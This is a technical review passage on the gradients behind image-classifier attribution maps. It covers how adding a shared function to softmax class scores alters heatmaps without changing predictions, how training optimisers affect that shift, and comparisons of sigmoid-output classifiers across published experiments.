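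They also tried the gradients of the softmax outputs, which "initially looked promising" but "did not yield good methods in our experiments". They report this only in a footnote, without figures or examples, so it is slight evidence against Wang and Wang's approach. The checks suggest a reason for the failure. In a network with a randomised final layer, the zebra gradient is random, and so is the difference between it and an average of the rivals' gradients. Multiplying either by the pixels of a bird photograph leaves a noisy picture of the bird. Subtracting the rivals' gradients would therefore fail the same check as the class score, even though it helps to separate species in a trained network.

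## Whether a class score means anything on its own

Adding the same quantity to every class score doesn't change the classifier's predictions. If the quantity is a constant, such as 100, it doesn't affect attribution either, because its derivative is zero. But if it varies with the input image, it changes the gradient of every class score.

### Adding the same function to every class score

Let $g(x)$ be any differentiable function of the input, and add it to every class score. The factor $e^{g}$ then appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of the denominator:

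$$\frac{\exp(z_k+g)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j+g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp(z_k)}{e^{g}\sum_j \exp(z_j)} = p_k$$

The probabilities stay the same for every input, and so do the loss and its gradient. The class-score gradient, however, becomes $\nabla z_k + \nabla g$. The decomposition of the loss gradient shows where the extra term goes:

$$(\nabla z_y+\nabla g) - \sum_j p_j(\nabla z_j+\nabla g) = \nabla z_y - \sum_j p_j\nabla z_j$$

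Since the probabilities sum to one, the average contains a single $\nabla g$, which cancels the $\nabla g$ in front. The same cancellation leaves the mean, top-rival and weighted contrasts unchanged.

In the zebra example, suppose someone adds 3 to the saddle weight of every class. The saddle weights become 3 for zebra, 5 for horse and 3 for car.

| Feature | Zebra gradient before | Zebra gradient after | Weighted contrast, before and after |
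|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hooves | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Saddle | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Wheels | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The saddle now has the largest value in the zebra score's gradient, although a saddle still makes the classifier less likely to answer "zebra". Multiplying the gradient by the input helps only if the picture has no saddle. With a faint saddle of 0.35, the product for the saddle is 1.05, compared with 1.00 for grass and 0.70 for stripes.

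A more extreme choice is $g = -z_{\text{zebra}}$. The zebra score is then zero for every picture and its map is blank, yet the classifier recognises zebras as well as before. Similarly, subtracting 1 from every class's grass weight makes all those weights zero without changing any prediction. The class-score gradient of 1 for grass is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on the savannah. The evidence would be stronger if grass raised the zebra score more than it raised the others.

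Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual class scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas similarly conclude that Integrated Gradients must use probabilities to give networks with the same outputs the same attributions.

This argument assumes that the probabilities are the network's real output. Someone who treats the class scores as the output can reply that the two zebra classifiers are different functions and should have different maps. Lerma and Lucas answer that training would then need a target value for each class score, which cross-entropy does not provide. Even the standard software function that takes class scores as input applies a softmax internally before computing the loss.

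### Moving a heatmap without changing a prediction

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied this edit to a VGG19 pretrained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the upper-left position of its last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every class score.

In a photograph with a soccer ball, the edited network's class-score Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball" highlighted the upper-left corner. The map for "maze" highlighted the same corner, although the original network's map for that class highlighted the lines on the grass. The same happened with a photograph of a dog. The heatmaps made from probabilities didn't change in any of the three cases.

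The algebra guarantees this outcome, so the photographs illustrate it more than they test it. The corner map correctly shows that the edited soccer-ball score depends heavily on the corner, but every other class score depends on the corner in the same way. Lerma and Lucas contrast this with a network that recognises horses by a watermark in the training pictures. A heatmap highlighting the watermark would reveal a real fault in that network, whereas the edited VGG19 has no such fault.

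They suggest that an attacker could use such an edit to undermine confidence in a published model, and that the edit would be hard to notice because the model's outputs would stay the same. Someone who inspected the network's structure could still find the extra connection, but an edit to the existing weights would be harder to find.

*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) makes an edit of this second kind to linear classifiers that take their features from a frozen, pretrained network. Adding the same vector to every class's weights, as in the saddle example, gives a second classifier with identical predictions. The paper compares two such classifiers on the class "bighorn", using maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. The localisation test puts pictures of different classes in a grid and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the picture of the class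 being explained. One classifier scored 65.7 per cent and the other 11.9 per cent. Attribution spread evenly over a two-by-two grid would score 25 per cent.

A localisation score can therefore depend as much on the common shift as on what the classifier uses to tell classes apart. But Gairola and colleagues constructed this pair by hand, so while it proves that both classifiers can have the same cross-entropy loss, it doesn't show whether training ever produces the worse one. They suspect that the common shift is why ordinary linear classifiers localise poorly, and they test this by training with sigmoid outputs, where a common shift does change the loss.

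### Class scores as a density model

If class-score gradients can be almost anything, why do their maps so often look sensible? Srinivas and Fleuret look for the answer in a second model hidden in the class scores, which describes how likely each picture is. They define the joint density of a picture $x$ and a class $k$ as

$$p(x,k) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total over all pictures and classes. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax, so this density agrees with the classifier's predictions. If all classes are equally common, the density of pictures within class $k$ is proportional to $\exp(z_k(x))$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the picture, $\nabla z_k = \nabla \log p(x \mid k)$. On this reading, the zebra gradient shows how to make a picture more typical of zebras, and a change of that kind could also make it more typical of horses.

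The class score then splits into two parts:

$$z_k = \log p_k + \log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

A class score is the sum of two terms: the log-probability of the class, and the log-sum-exp of all the class scores. If the scores are taken to define a joint density over pictures and classes, the second term is the log-density of the picture regardless of its class, up to a constant. Adding the same amount to every class score changes only this second term.

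| Feature | Zebra gradient | Log-probability part | Density part | Density part after adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hooves | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Saddle | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Wheels | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Grass gets its whole value from the density part. The split also suggests one reason maximising a class score generates better pictures than maximising a probability. Only the class score includes a term for how likely the picture is. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the images Simonyan and colleagues generated are peaks of this implicit density, so they may be of limited use for understanding how a network separates classes.

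Cross-entropy loss doesn't train the density implied by the class scores to match the distribution of real images. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that the two match to some extent anyway, and that this match gives the gradient maps their structure.

#### The CIFAR-100 experiments

To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained in the ordinary way. The second added *score matching*, which fits a density through its gradients and so avoids computing $Z$. In practice, the added penalty is lower for networks whose class score has a small gradient at each training picture and falls when a little random noise is added to the picture, so that real pictures sit near peaks of the density. A further term keeps the network from putting a sharp spike on every training picture.

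The third version penalised only the size of the gradient. The fourth, "anti-score-matching", reversed the noise part, rewarding networks whose class score rises around training pictures, up to a limit.

To judge each density, the researchers started from random inputs and changed the pixels to raise a class score. They then measured how accurately a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class in the resulting images, which gives the "GAN-test" score.

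| Training | Accuracy (%) | GAN-test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Gradient-size penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |

None of the generated pictures look realistic, but those from the second and third networks are smoother.

To test attribution, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant with the picture's mean value, and tracked accuracy. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best, and the anti-score-matched one did worst. The two best networks might simply tolerate altered pictures better, so they repeated the test using the ordinary network for all predictions and the four networks only for the gradient maps. Maps from the same two networks still did best. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

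In the second test, another network's gradients were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels the ordinary network could do without. The other network's gradients contain no information about the ordinary network's weights, so they probably did better by separating the object from the background, since most classifiers can lose some background. If so, they are better at showing what is in the image, which doesn't necessarily make them a better explanation of the ordinary network.

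Other results also complicate the density explanation. The gradient penalty scored higher than score matching on the GAN-test without explicitly fitting a density. Srinivas and Fleuret found this surprising and inferred that the penalty fits a density implicitly. It is at least as likely that both penalties smooth the gradients, and that smoother gradients give better pictures and cleaner maps regardless of the density. In a search over 20 settings of the score-matching penalty, 7 scored below the ordinary network's 59.47 on the GAN-test, including two where training had largely failed. The ordinary network also gave noisy pictures a higher density than real ones, which counts against the idea that its maps look sensible because its density resembles the real one.

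Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid class-score gradients or, failing that, to use them only on networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty. Their experiments give some support to the fallback advice. But the experiments compare different networks, so they don't show that the loss gradient explains a given network better than the class-score gradient does. The argument for avoiding class-score gradients altogether depends on the common shift.

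#### Deletion tests scored on class scores

The density reading also affects how to test a map. If a deletion turns picture $x$ into $x'$, the change in the class score is

$$z_k(x') - z_k(x) = \log\frac{p(x' \mid k)}{p(x \mid k)}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a deletion test that tracks class scores measures changes in the implicit density, and they recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

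The objection holds even without the density reading, because adding the same $g(x)$ to every class score changes the test result by $g(x') - g(x)$. For the edited zebra classifier and the photograph with a faint saddle, deleting the saddle lowers the zebra score by 1.05, more than deleting any other feature, but raises the probability of zebra from about 0.46 to 0.6. A map that ranked the saddle as the best evidence for a zebra would therefore do well on the test.

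Tracking probabilities, however, favours maps made from probabilities. An alternative is to track the difference between two class scores, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score and doesn't saturate as softmax probabilities do. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used this difference to test DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. They tried to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 or a 6 by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image. They chose the pixels with the largest difference between the two digits' attributions and measured the change in the log-odds between the digits, which equals the change in the score difference. This test suits questions about a particular pair of classes, but it doesn't show what supports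 the 8 against the other digits.

### A ripple in the loss gradient

Srinivas and Fleuret accept that loss gradients are also unreliable, because they too can be manipulated. They add a small, high-frequency sine wave, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its derivative by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while a derivative can change by as much as 10, compared with a loss gradient of 0.8 for stripes in the zebra example.

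Even with this concession, the two targets are not equally vulnerable. The common shift leaves every prediction exactly the same and can be as simple as three times the saddle feature. The ripple changes the loss slightly and must complete a full cycle about every 0.0006 units of the input. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of a picture, as SmoothGrad does, would mostly cancel the ripple if the noise is much wider than one cycle, but it would leave the saddle's extra 3 unchanged. A ripple can also disturb class-score gradients, so it is a reason for caution about gradients in general.

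### What training does to the common shift

Lerma and Lucas suggest that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities but very different class-score gradients. They don't give an example that arose from training, and such an example is unlikely with plain gradient descent because of the arithmetic of the last layer.

Let $h$ be the final features, so that $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and let $t_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - t_k$. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the weights $w_k$ is $(p_k - t_k)h$. Summing over classes gives

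$$\sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \Big(\sum_k p_k - \sum_k t_k\Big)h = (1-1)\,h = 0$$

Each step of gradient descent raises some classes' weights for a feature and lowers the others' by the same total, so the sum of the weights never changes. For the zebra photograph, $p_k - t_k$ is −0.4 for zebra, 0.3 for horse and 0.1 for car, and the stripes feature has a value of 0.35. With a learning rate of 1, one training step raises zebra's stripes weight by 0.14 and lowers those of horse and car by 0.105 and 0.035. The sum also stays the same with softened labels, provided they sum to one.

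*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) derives this as one case of a general rule. If a change to a network's parameters never affects the loss, the loss gradient has no component in the direction of that change, and very small gradient steps conserve a corresponding quantity. For the softmax, the conserved quantity is the sum of each final feature's weights across the classes. Training often includes *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero. The sum then shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the strength of the decay and not on the data.

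They tested the prediction on a VGG-16 that they trained for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of images. The measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. The predictions also held with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, although very high momentum made the sums oscillate.

Weight decay can be slow to act. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training pictures, so 100 epochs with their batch size of 256 take about 39,000 steps. At their learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 would leave about two thirds of the starting sum, while 0.005 would leave almost nothing. But the starting sum is usually small relative to the number of classes, because training begins with random weights centred on zero. The mean of 1,000 independent random weights is typically about a thirtieth the size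 of a single weight.

The mean class score is the mean weight vector times $h$, plus the mean of the constants $b_k$. If the mean weight vector is close to zero, the mean class score hardly varies from picture to picture, however complicated the layers below. In the exact case, where the mean class score is always zero,

$$z_k = \log p_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \log p_j$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The probabilities then determine every class score, so two networks with the same probabilities must have the same class-score gradients. This also suggests a simpler answer to Srinivas and Fleuret's question about why the maps look sensible. The softmax allows arbitrary common shifts, but ordinary training hardly uses that freedom. Their ordinary network fits this account, since they trained it by SGD with momentum. Their added penalties act directly on the class score, so those networks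 needn't conserve the sum.

The formula also shows that a class score in such a network compares the class with the average of all classes, on a logarithmic scale. Training that started with weights near zero could not give a feature such as grass a weight of 1 for all three classes, though grass could still raise the zebra and horse scores and lower the car score. So the class-score gradient of a network trained this way would reveal a background that favours some classes over others, but not one that favours them all equally.

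If the class-score gradients sum to zero, the mean contrast is exactly $K/(K-1)$ times the class-score gradient, where $K$ is the number of classes. This helps to explain why Wang and Wang found that mean-contrast maps for 200 bird species looked almost the same as class-score maps. With 200 species, the factor is 200/199, which is too close to 1 to make a visible difference in a heatmap. Whichever optimiser they used, the resemblance suggests that their classifier had little common shift, because the mean contrast removes any such shift and removing a large one would have changed the maps.

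### Where a common shift can survive

Training cannot remove a shift common to all class scores, because of the same identity that stops it from creating one. In the VGG19 that Lerma and Lucas edited, the derivative of the loss with respect to the added quantity is zero, so further training would change the other weights exactly as in the original network. Weight decay would shrink a shift stored in the last layer's weights, but not one that comes through a separate connection with a fixed multiplier of 10. The last-layer argument is therefore little evidence that a downloaded network of unknown history has no common shift.

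It also fails for Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, which makes all the steps the same size on the first update. If the first picture were the zebra, the stripes weight for zebra would rise by one step and the stripes weights for horse and car would each fall by one step, so the sum of the three would fall by one step. In general, the steps cancel only if every class has the same divisor.

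In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) prove that SGD, with or without momentum, keeps the mean of the output vectors fixed, while Adam generally moves it. Their language models have about 50,000 classes, one for each token, and a token's output vector is its set of last-layer weights. They found that the average squared gradient, which determines the divisor in Adam's updates, is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs. Token frequencies can differ by several orders of magnitude.

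They trained models with 125 million to 760 million parameters on 5 to 20 billion tokens. With standard Adam, the length of the mean output vector was 0.63 to 0.82 times the average length of the individual vectors. The smallest model's ratio rose from 0.67 to 0.75 and then 0.82 as the training data grew. With Coupled Adam, their variant in which all tokens share divisors, the ratios were 0.01 to 0.03. Their analysis assumes that the output vectors also represent the input tokens, but changing the optimiser removed nearly all of the shift, so the vectors' use for input tokens can't be the main cause.

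The gradient of a token's class score with respect to the final features is the token's output vector, so these ratios apply directly to attribution. A large part of that gradient can be the same for every token in the vocabulary and have no effect on the predictions.

An image classifier trained with Adam should have a smaller shift if its classes are about equally common, because Adam's divisors would then be similar across classes. The measurements from Kunin and colleagues don't settle this, since they trained their network with SGD.

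Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, treat the shift as a problem for training because it can make class scores so large that rounding errors distort the probabilities. In an example they take from earlier work, one class has a score of 128.5 and ten others have scores of 128. Rounding 128.5 down to 128 lowers that class's probability from 0.142 to 0.091. To prevent such errors, they subtract the mean output vector from every output vector after each training step, which changes no probability in exact arithmetic. At high learning rates, their models trained without this step were the first to become unstable.

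A more common remedy, *z-loss*, penalises the square of $\log\sum_j\exp(z_j)$, which pulls it towards zero. If it were zero for all inputs, each class score would equal the log-probability of its class, and the class-score gradient would be the loss gradient with its sign flipped. The penalty is weak, so this can hold only approximately. Still, two networks that make the same predictions could have different class-score maps because one was trained with z-loss and the other without it.

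### Subtracting the mean class score

A simple repair is to differentiate the class score minus the mean of all class scores:

$$z_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j z_j$$

Any function added to every class score is also added to their mean, so it cancels. The calculation needs only one backward pass. For the zebra classifier with 3 added to every saddle weight, it gives:

| Feature | Zebra gradient | Mean over the three classes | Difference |
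|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Hooves | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Saddle | 3 | 3.67 | −0.67 |
| Wheels | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The edit does not change the last column, which is two thirds of the mean contrast because the mean here includes the zebra class. The same subtraction would remove the false corner from Lerma and Lucas's heatmaps.

In DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues compute each feature's contribution to the class scores rather than to the softmax outputs, to avoid saturation. They then subtract the feature's mean contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class. They justify the subtraction by noting that adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the softmax output.

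An earlier paper on DeepLIFT, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), applies the correction to the last layer's weights instead. For each input to that layer, it subtracts the mean weight across classes, so an input with the same weight for every class contributes nothing. The two versions agree when the last layer is linear.

Subtracting the gradient of the mean class score from the gradient of a class score should change the map very little if the network was trained by plain gradient descent. If it was trained with Adam, or if we don't know how it was trained, the subtraction removes a part of the map that has no bearing on the predictions. Comparing the two gradients shows how large that part is.

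Like the mean contrast, the subtraction counts close rivals no more than other classes. Suppose 50 of a classifier's 1,000 classes are hoofed animals, each with a weight of 1 on hooves, and the other classes have a weight of 0. The mean weight is 0.05, so hooves keep a value of 0.95 in the corrected zebra map. If horse is the only serious rival, hooves don't help distinguish zebra from horse, and the weighted contrast gives them a value close to zero.

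## Training class scores separately with sigmoid outputs

Subtracting the mean class score corrects an attribution map after training. Gairola and colleagues instead change the training loss so that a shift shared by all class scores increases the loss. Minimizing the loss should then remove the shift. If it does, a map can use the gradient of one class score without subtracting the mean.

### One yes-or-no question per class

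A softmax classifier picks one answer from a list. A classifier with sigmoid outputs answers a separate question for each class: is this a zebra, is this a horse, is this a car? The output for class $k$ is $s_k = \sigma(z_k) = 1/(1+\exp(-z_k))$, and the outputs don't have to sum to one. Let the label $t_k$ be 1 if the picture belongs to class $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The loss for that class is the *binary cross-entropy*:

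$$\ell_k = -t_k \log \sigma(z_k) - (1-t_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_k)\big)$$

Since the derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, the derivative of $\ell_k$ with respect to $z_k$ simplifies to $\sigma(z_k) - t_k$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \ell_k = \big(\sigma(z_k) - t_k\big)\nabla z_k$$

The gradient of the zebra loss depends only on the zebra score and equals that score's gradient multiplied by one number for the whole picture. The zebra loss, sigmoid output and score therefore all produce the same map after rescaling, apart from the sign.

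That holds only for the loss of a single class. Training code adds up the losses of all the classes, and anyone who differentiates the total gets the mixture back:

$$-\nabla \sum_k \ell_k = (1-s_y)\nabla z_y - \sum_{k\neq y} s_k \nabla z_k$$

If the sigmoid outputs were 0.6 for zebra, 0.3 for horse and 0.1 for car, with the same weights as in the zebra example, the loss gradient would be the same as with softmax, including the −0.6 for the saddle.

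With sigmoid outputs, adding the same number to every class score can raise the loss. For example, the loss rises if a zebra picture has class scores of 2, −2 and −3 and 3 is added to each.

| Output | Zebra | Horse | Car | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, before and after the shift | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid, before | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Sigmoid, after | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 2.01 |

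After the shift, the sigmoid classifier gives a fairly high probability that the zebra is also a horse, and its total loss is almost seven times as large. The derivative of the total loss with respect to a common shift is $\sum_k s_k - \sum_k t_k$, so for each picture the loss is lowest at exactly one shift, where the outputs sum to the number of true labels. In the classifier with 3 added to every saddle weight, training on each saddled horse would push the zebra and car scores back down.

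Sigmoid outputs also give the zero point of a class score a meaning. A positive score means "more likely than not", so the zebra score on a bus picture has to be negative. A softmax classifier can give the same picture a zebra score of 5 without penalty, provided the bus score is much higher.

#### Rivals in the training data

Rival classes have gone from the gradient formula, but pictures of horses and cars are still the training examples of "not a zebra". Their influence is easiest to see in an idealised case. If every picture has exactly one label, the best possible zebra output is the true probability of zebra given the picture, for sigmoid and softmax classifiers alike. The sigmoid class score is then

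$$z_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

A perfectly trained sigmoid score would equal the log-odds of its class, whose gradient is the weighted contrast, so the score would already be a comparison with the rival classes. In the zebra example, if the softmax probabilities were the true ones, a saddle would lower the score and grass wouldn't change it.

Real classifiers fall short of this because a linear final layer has one fixed weight for each feature and class, while the weighted contrast changes from picture to picture as different rival classes become plausible. The weights of a sigmoid classifier are therefore a compromise over the whole training set. If most of the non-zebra pictures show cars on roads, grass will probably get a positive zebra weight, even though it doesn't help to tell a zebra from a horse.

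The compromise depends on which pictures count as zebras, not on how the other pictures are divided into classes. If the features are frozen and only a linear layer is trained, splitting "horse" into "pony" and "carthorse" doesn't change the zebra weights, though it could in a softmax classifier. This partly answers the worry about adding a tiger class, but new tiger pictures would still change the zebra weights because they add negative examples.

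### Changing only the last layer

Gairola and colleagues froze pretrained networks and trained only a final linear classifier on ImageNet, once with cross-entropy and once with binary cross-entropy. Any difference in the attribution maps therefore comes from the last layer. Their ordinary ResNet-50 networks had learned features from labels, from unlabelled pictures (using MoCo v2, BYOL or DINO), or from captioned pictures (using CLIP). They also tested vision transformers and *B-cos* networks, whose layers encourage weights to align with their inputs so that a weighted sum of pixels can summarise the network's calculation.

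For the grid localisation test, they used 500 three-by-three grids of confidently classified pictures, so attribution spread evenly would score 11 per cent. These are the results for ordinary ResNet-50 networks with layer-wise relevance propagation:

| Pretraining | Accuracy, cross-entropy (%) | Accuracy, binary (%) | Grid score, cross-entropy (%) | Grid score, binary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 75.5 | 75.6 | 9 | 32 |
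| MoCo v2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 70.1 | 69.3 | 48 | 66 |
| DINO | 71.2 | 70.6 | 52 | 92 |

Changing one layer raised CLIP's grid score from 19 to 51 per cent. For a B-cos network pretrained with labels, it raised the score of the built-in explanation from 15 to 87 per cent and slightly improved accuracy. Across the B-cos and ordinary ResNets, the largest loss of accuracy was 1.3 points.

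#### Methods that gained little

Gradient times input and Grad-CAM, the two methods closest to a class-score gradient, improved much less consistently. On the ordinary network pretrained with labels, binary cross-entropy raised gradient times input from 10 to 18 per cent and Grad-CAM from 16 to 42 per cent. On the ordinary networks pretrained without labels, neither method improved consistently. Under binary cross-entropy, Grad-CAM's heatmaps became more diffuse with MoCo v2 and BYOL features and more concentrated with DINO features.

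Gairola and colleagues blame the gradient times input result on the noisiness of pixel gradients in deep networks. This is plausible, since a grid test can't reveal a better classifier if noise scatters the attribution over all nine pictures. For Grad-CAM, they cite earlier findings that it can focus on the background in networks trained without labels.

The Grad-CAM result does not fit well with the theory that the common shift causes poor localisation. When a linear classifier follows an average over positions, the derivative of a class score with respect to the last feature maps is the classifier's weights divided by the number of positions. Any common shift in those weights therefore carries over directly to Grad-CAM. If removing the shift were the main benefit of binary cross-entropy, Grad-CAM should have been among the methods that improved most reliably.

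A deletion test also gave mixed results. Gairola and colleagues removed pixels in order, starting with those the map ranked least important, so the prediction should stay steady longer when the map is good. On ordinary ResNets, the binary classifiers were consistently steadier only with relevance propagation. On B-cos networks, they were steadier with most methods, but the cross-entropy classifiers were steadier with Grad-CAM.

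B-cos transformers gained 20 to 33 points with their built-in explanations. On ordinary transformers, the largest improvements, 4.4 to 15.7 points, came from a method that traces relevance back through the attention layers for a chosen class. Attention rollout also improved, by 0.4 to 4.8 points. But as the paper describes it, rollout multiplies the network's attention matrices together, and these are frozen and so identical for both classifiers. Unless the software also used the class score, the improvement can't have come from the training loss. The researchers built the grids separately for each classifier from the pictures it classified most confidently. The improvement may have come from this choice of pictures, so a gain of a few points on this test is weak evidence.

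#### Is the common shift responsible?

The experiment is strong evidence that the training loss affects localisation, but switching to binary cross-entropy changes more than the common shift. It also trains the classifier to give each class a score below zero on pictures of other classes. Because the grid test counts only positive attribution, this alone could raise the localisation score by making attribution on the eight wrong pictures negative.

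To separate the two explanations, one could subtract the mean weight vector from each class's weights in the cross-entropy classifier and repeat the grid test. The subtraction changes none of the classifier's predictions. If the score rose to the level of the binary classifier, the common shift would be the cause. Gairola and colleagues don't report this control.

Gairola and colleagues trained their classifiers with Adam, which, unlike plain gradient descent, can build up a shift common to all the class scores. That might help to explain why their cross-entropy baseline was so weak. Their ResNet-50 with label pretraining and cross-entropy scored 16 per cent with Grad-CAM, not far above chance. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, found that Grad-CAM localised well in a similar two-by-two grid test on two ImageNet networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. The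 networks and grids differ between the two studies, so the explanation involving Adam is only a suspicion, but a softmax loss evidently doesn't always lead to poor localisation.

The classifier's form matters as well as its loss. When Gairola and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a three-layer B-cos one, still trained with binary cross-entropy, accuracy on ordinary DINO features rose from 70.6 to 73.1 per cent and the grid score for Integrated Gradients rose from 70 to 89. Ordinary multi-layer classifiers also improved accuracy, but in several cases their grid scores fell. Even with sigmoid outputs, a class score can still respond strongly to images of other classes.

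### A second classifier for the heatmap

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) aims to improve heatmaps without changing the predictions. Retraining the last layer would replace the classifier, so the paper keeps the softmax classifier and adds a sigmoid branch beside it. Both branches use the same frozen features. The sigmoid branch has the same structure as the softmax branch, but it starts with new weights and is trained with binary cross-entropy. At test time, the softmax branch chooses the class and the sigmoid branch produces the heatmap for it.

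They also give each positive example 999 times the weight of a negative one, because a picture in a 1,000-class dataset is a positive example for one class and a negative example for 999. Before combining the feature maps, they set negative channel weights to zero so that only features that raise the score contribute to the heatmap.

#### The average drop test

Oh and Noh tested the heatmaps on datasets of birds and cars by multiplying each picture by its heatmap, which darkens the regions marked as unimportant, and running the network on the result. *Average drop* is the percentage by which the score of the predicted class falls, counting rises as zero, so lower is better. The table includes plain class activation maps (CAM), Grad-CAM's predecessor, which uses the last layer's weights directly, and Layer-CAM, which multiplies features by gradients position by position and discards negative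 gradients.

| Network and map | Birds, softmax | Birds, sigmoid branch | Cars, softmax | Cars, sigmoid branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 45.36 | 37.20 | 31.45 | 43.58 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 38.88 | 35.66 | 56.10 | 9.96 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 44.17 | 13.86 | 48.86 | 3.77 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 46.38 | 19.07 | 29.53 | 3.66 |
| ResNet-50, Layer-CAM | 43.69 | 19.07 | 22.64 | 3.66 |

Most of the improvements are large, but for VGG-16 on the cars, the drop with plain CAM rises by 12 points while the drop with Grad-CAM falls by 46. The two versions of VGG-16 have different final layers, which may be part of the reason. In their discussion, Oh and Noh mention two smaller reversals but not this one.

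A more basic problem with these numbers is that Oh and Noh don't say which branch they come from. The network now has two branches, so it gives two confidences for each class, and the paper says only that it measures the "target class score". The comparison is fair if they used the softmax output for every row, but if each row used the output of the branch that made its map, the numbers within a column measure different things.

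Darkening a picture could lower a softmax output much more than a sigmoid output. The dataset has 196 car models, so the positive examples have a weight of 195, and an ideally trained sigmoid branch would multiply the true odds of each class by 195. Suppose that darkening a picture lowers the true probability of its class from 0.9 to 0.3. A softmax output would fall by 67 per cent. The sigmoid output would fall from 0.999 to 0.988, or about 1 per cent. A drop of 3.66 per cent might therefore mean that the heatmaps are excellent, or that the sigmoid output hardly changes whichever part of the picture is darkened.

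Bright maps also improve the average drop. A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere would leave the picture unchanged and get the best possible score, zero. Oh and Noh therefore also count how often the darkened picture scores higher than the original, which can't happen with a heatmap that leaves the picture unchanged. With ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM, that share rose from 14.56 to 41.41 per cent on the cars but only from 13.07 to 13.22 per cent on the birds, although the average drop for the birds fell by more than half. The result for the birds could come from maps that just keep more of the picture.

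#### How much comes from clamping?

Setting negative weights to zero could improve a heatmap whichever branch it came from. ResNet-50 provides a control for this effect. Its last layer is linear and follows an average over positions, so each channel has the same gradient at every position. This makes Layer-CAM equivalent to Grad-CAM with its negative weights set to zero. As expected, the two methods have identical drops in the sigmoid results.

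In the softmax row for Layer-CAM, clamping without the sigmoid branch lowers the drop from 46.38 to 43.69 on the birds and from 29.53 to 22.64 on the cars. Clamping therefore accounts for a small part of the improvement on this network. The rest comes from the sigmoid branch or from a change in which output's confidence was measured.

Clamping matters more in the localisation tests. Oh and Noh drew a box around the bright part of each ImageNet image's heatmap for the true class and counted how often it overlapped the object's box by at least half of the two boxes' combined area.

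| Network and map | Softmax (%) | Sigmoid, signed weights (%) | Sigmoid, clamped weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 59.54 | 53.92 | 59.57 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 49.02 | 56.90 | 59.43 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 60.80 | 50.22 | 62.68 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 55.28 | 54.60 | 53.61 |

With signed weights, the sigmoid branch localised worse than the softmax branch in three of the four cases and clearly better only for Grad-CAM on VGG-16. For plain CAM, clamping the sigmoid branch's weights turned a sizeable deficit into a tie on VGG-16 and a small advantage on ResNet-50. The softmax weights weren't clamped in any of these comparisons, so it's unclear whether the sigmoid branch itself contributes anything to the plain CAM results.

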